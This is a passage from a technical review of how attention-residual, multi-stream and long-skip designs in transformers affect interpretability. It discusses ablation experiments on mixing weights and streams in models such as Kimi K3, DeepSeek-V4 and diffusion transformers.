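Only the result with the original weights measures the direct effect of A's content. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, makes the same separation for gradients. If g is the gradient with respect to hₗ and zᵢ is source i's score, the gradient for that source is

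αᵢg + αᵢ(g · (oᵢ − hₗ))∇zᵢ.

The first term is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of changing the weights. Attribution patching that lets gradients flow through the softmax adds the two.

The variant in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) divides the vector into slices with a separate softmax for each, so one edge has several coefficients. Qin and colleagues' variant first combines each output with those of up to 11 preceding tokens, so a connection across depth can also carry information between positions in the text.

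### Large models that use these designs

By late 2026, several large language models no longer used a plain residual sum. Raschka reports that both DeepSeek-V4 models use four-stream mHC, and LMSYS (2026) gives their sizes. Qin and colleagues report that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses attention residuals at a similar scale. Zhao and colleagues describe two other multi-stream designs, from Tencent and Alibaba. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with grouped attention residuals.

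| Model | Skip connections |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | mHC with four streams |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | mHC with four streams |
| Kimi K3 | Attention residuals with eight groups |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | Attention residuals with eight blocks per group |
| Hy4-preview | Four-stream hyper-connections without mixing |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Four branches with learned gates |

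Grouping hides most of the individual connections in such models. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, or 186 blocks, which gives 17,578 possible edges. According to Su, each block weights at most nine sources, so there are at most about 1,700 weights per token, fewer than one for every ten edges.

### What a large mixing weight shows

These weights do not reliably show which early layers a late block uses. Each weight multiplies a whole vector, and the block may not use the direction in which a particular feature lies. The vector may also be short, since attention residuals normalise the keys but not the values. The weights must sum to 1, so some source receives weight even when none is useful.

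The features that determine a source's weight may not be the ones an analyst is studying. With a single softmax, every dimension of the source's vector gets the same weight, so a feature can arrive at high strength because the block uses something else from that source. Su found that Kimi K3's queries were concentrated in the equivalent of about 603 of their 7,168 coordinates, so most of what a source contains has little influence on its weight.

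In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested the weights directly in a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters and eight groups. In each of 200 prompts, the model had to look up a value in a short list and choose among four answers. For each kind of source, Javadov set the weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

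| Source | Receiving blocks | Average weight | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Attention | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Embedding | MLP | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older completed groups | Attention | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Older completed groups | MLP | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed group | Attention | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| Latest completed group | MLP | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current group | Attention | 0.338 | 2.44 |
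| Current group | MLP | 0.603 | 1.25 |

MLP blocks gave the current group more than twice as much weight as the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current group. Nearly all of that damage came from MLPs in the first third of the model. The effect of older groups came mainly from attention in the last third, which is evidence of a real long-range connection.

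Part of the mismatch may arise because the table averages weights over all depths at the final token, whereas early blocks have few other sources to use if the embedding is removed. The model also answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Even so, the results rule out using average weights to rank importance.

Javadov's control shows that a weight can be visible yet carry no information. The control was an ordinary Qwen3 model loaded into the attention-residual software with a fixed rule for the weights, and it gave the current group an average weight of 0.84 whatever the prompt.

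Small weights can also matter. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest write weights for each token in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and rescaled those two, GSM8K accuracy fell from 95.75% to 58.15%, while the MMLU score hardly changed. To show that a block uses an early feature, an experimenter therefore has to freeze the mixing weights, change that feature in the source for that block alone, and measure the result.

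### Ablating and restoring streams

Similar questions arise about whole streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC language model with 781 million parameters and four streams, and tested its streams in pairs:

1. Run the model normally, and save the streams and the mixing matrices.
2. Run it again with two streams set to zero at one layer and the mixing matrices frozen. Measure the KL divergence, which is how far the output probabilities move from the normal ones.
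3. Restore one of the two streams from the saved run, leave the other at zero, and measure the divergence again.

Recovery is the percentage by which the restoration reduces the divergence. The table gives averages over layers.

| Pair set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% | 25.71 |
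| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% | 5.83 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% | 4.69 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% | 22.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% | 15.86 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% | 1.29 |

Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar representations, as measured by how each arranged the same tokens relative to one another. But restoring stream 3 undid 82.42% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 undid only 66.56%. Peng and colleagues conclude that similar streams need not be interchangeable.

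That conclusion is well supported. Restoring stream 3 leaves the model in the same state as zeroing only stream 1, so by these figures losing stream 1 alone does about 18% of the joint damage, while losing stream 3 alone does about 33%. The gap between streams 0 and 1 is even larger, at almost 26 points.

The evidence that some streams are redundant is weaker. Peng and colleagues call streams 0 and 2 redundant because restoring either one recovers at least 74% of the damage. But the damage is measured by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. If two streams each push the same logit by the same amount, losing both does four times the damage of losing one, so restoring either recovers 75%. Recovery can therefore be high even when both streams matter and neither replaces the other. This calculation is only a rough guide, because setting a whole stream to zero is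 not a small change.

Peng and colleagues also replaced the activations of one stream at a time with those from a prompt that differed by one word. Streams 0 and 2 affected the predictions more than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2's effect stayed strong into the middle layers. They could not use the usual test of factual recall because the model answered only 65 of 21,919 prompts correctly.

### Long skips in diffusion transformers

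Most diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have only ordinary residual connections, but some also have long skips from the first half of the network to the second, like those in U-Net. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, add them with

x ← Linear(Norm(Concat(x, skip))).

As in a DenseNet, concatenation leaves the long connection visible in the weights. But the linear layer also multiplies everything already in the stream by a matrix, so earlier outputs do not pass through it unchanged, and a virtual weight across the layer has to include that matrix.

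Meng and colleagues trained the same model with and without long skips for 400,000 steps. The skips improved the model's images and made its middle layers' activations more useful for other tasks, such as matching corresponding points in two photographs, where accuracy rose from 34.68% to 41.10%. Better image generation did not explain the more useful activations, because a version with skips trained for only 100,000 steps made slightly worse images than the model without skips, but its activations still did better on five of six tests.

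Their explanation is that the network needs information about the noise in its input to make its final prediction. Without long skips, the middle layers have to carry that information in the same stream as the representation of the image. A long skip carries it around those layers. Estimates of the information in each layer support this. With long skips, the middle layers contained less information about the noise and more about the image.

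Meng and colleagues had less success testing the cause. They replaced the skip signal with fine image detail plus noise, then substituted unrelated noise or detail from another image. All three versions trained badly, and one produced no valid results. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of the other two failed to converge. The researchers conclude that both signals matter, without ranking them, but even this conclusion is uncertain because every replacement disrupted training.

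### A transformer designed for tracing

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, use two streams to make a network easier to interpret. The token stream t starts as the embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream e starts at zero, and only MLPs write to it:

t ← t + Attention(t + e, t), and e ← e + MLP(t + e).

Attention uses the sum of the streams for its queries and keys but takes its values only from t. This removes every edge from an MLP to the values of a later attention block. In the sixth layer, attention can receive values from six sources, compared with 11 in an ordinary transformer (the embedding and ten earlier blocks). A stricter version keeps t equal to the embedding throughout, which leaves one source. MLPs can still affect which tokens a head attends to, so the analyst has to trace queries and keys through both streams.

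In a small model trained on school materials, using two streams instead of one raised validation loss modestly, from 2.58 to 2.67, or to 2.66 with the token stream fixed. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with random embeddings raised it by 28%, less than removing the stream did, although the paper's discussion says the opposite.

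These ablations show that the model depends on both streams, especially the token stream. They do not test whether its circuits are easier to find. The architecture reduces the number of edges by design, but the MLPs still read from and write to a shared sum, where features can overlap and interfere as they do in an ordinary transformer.
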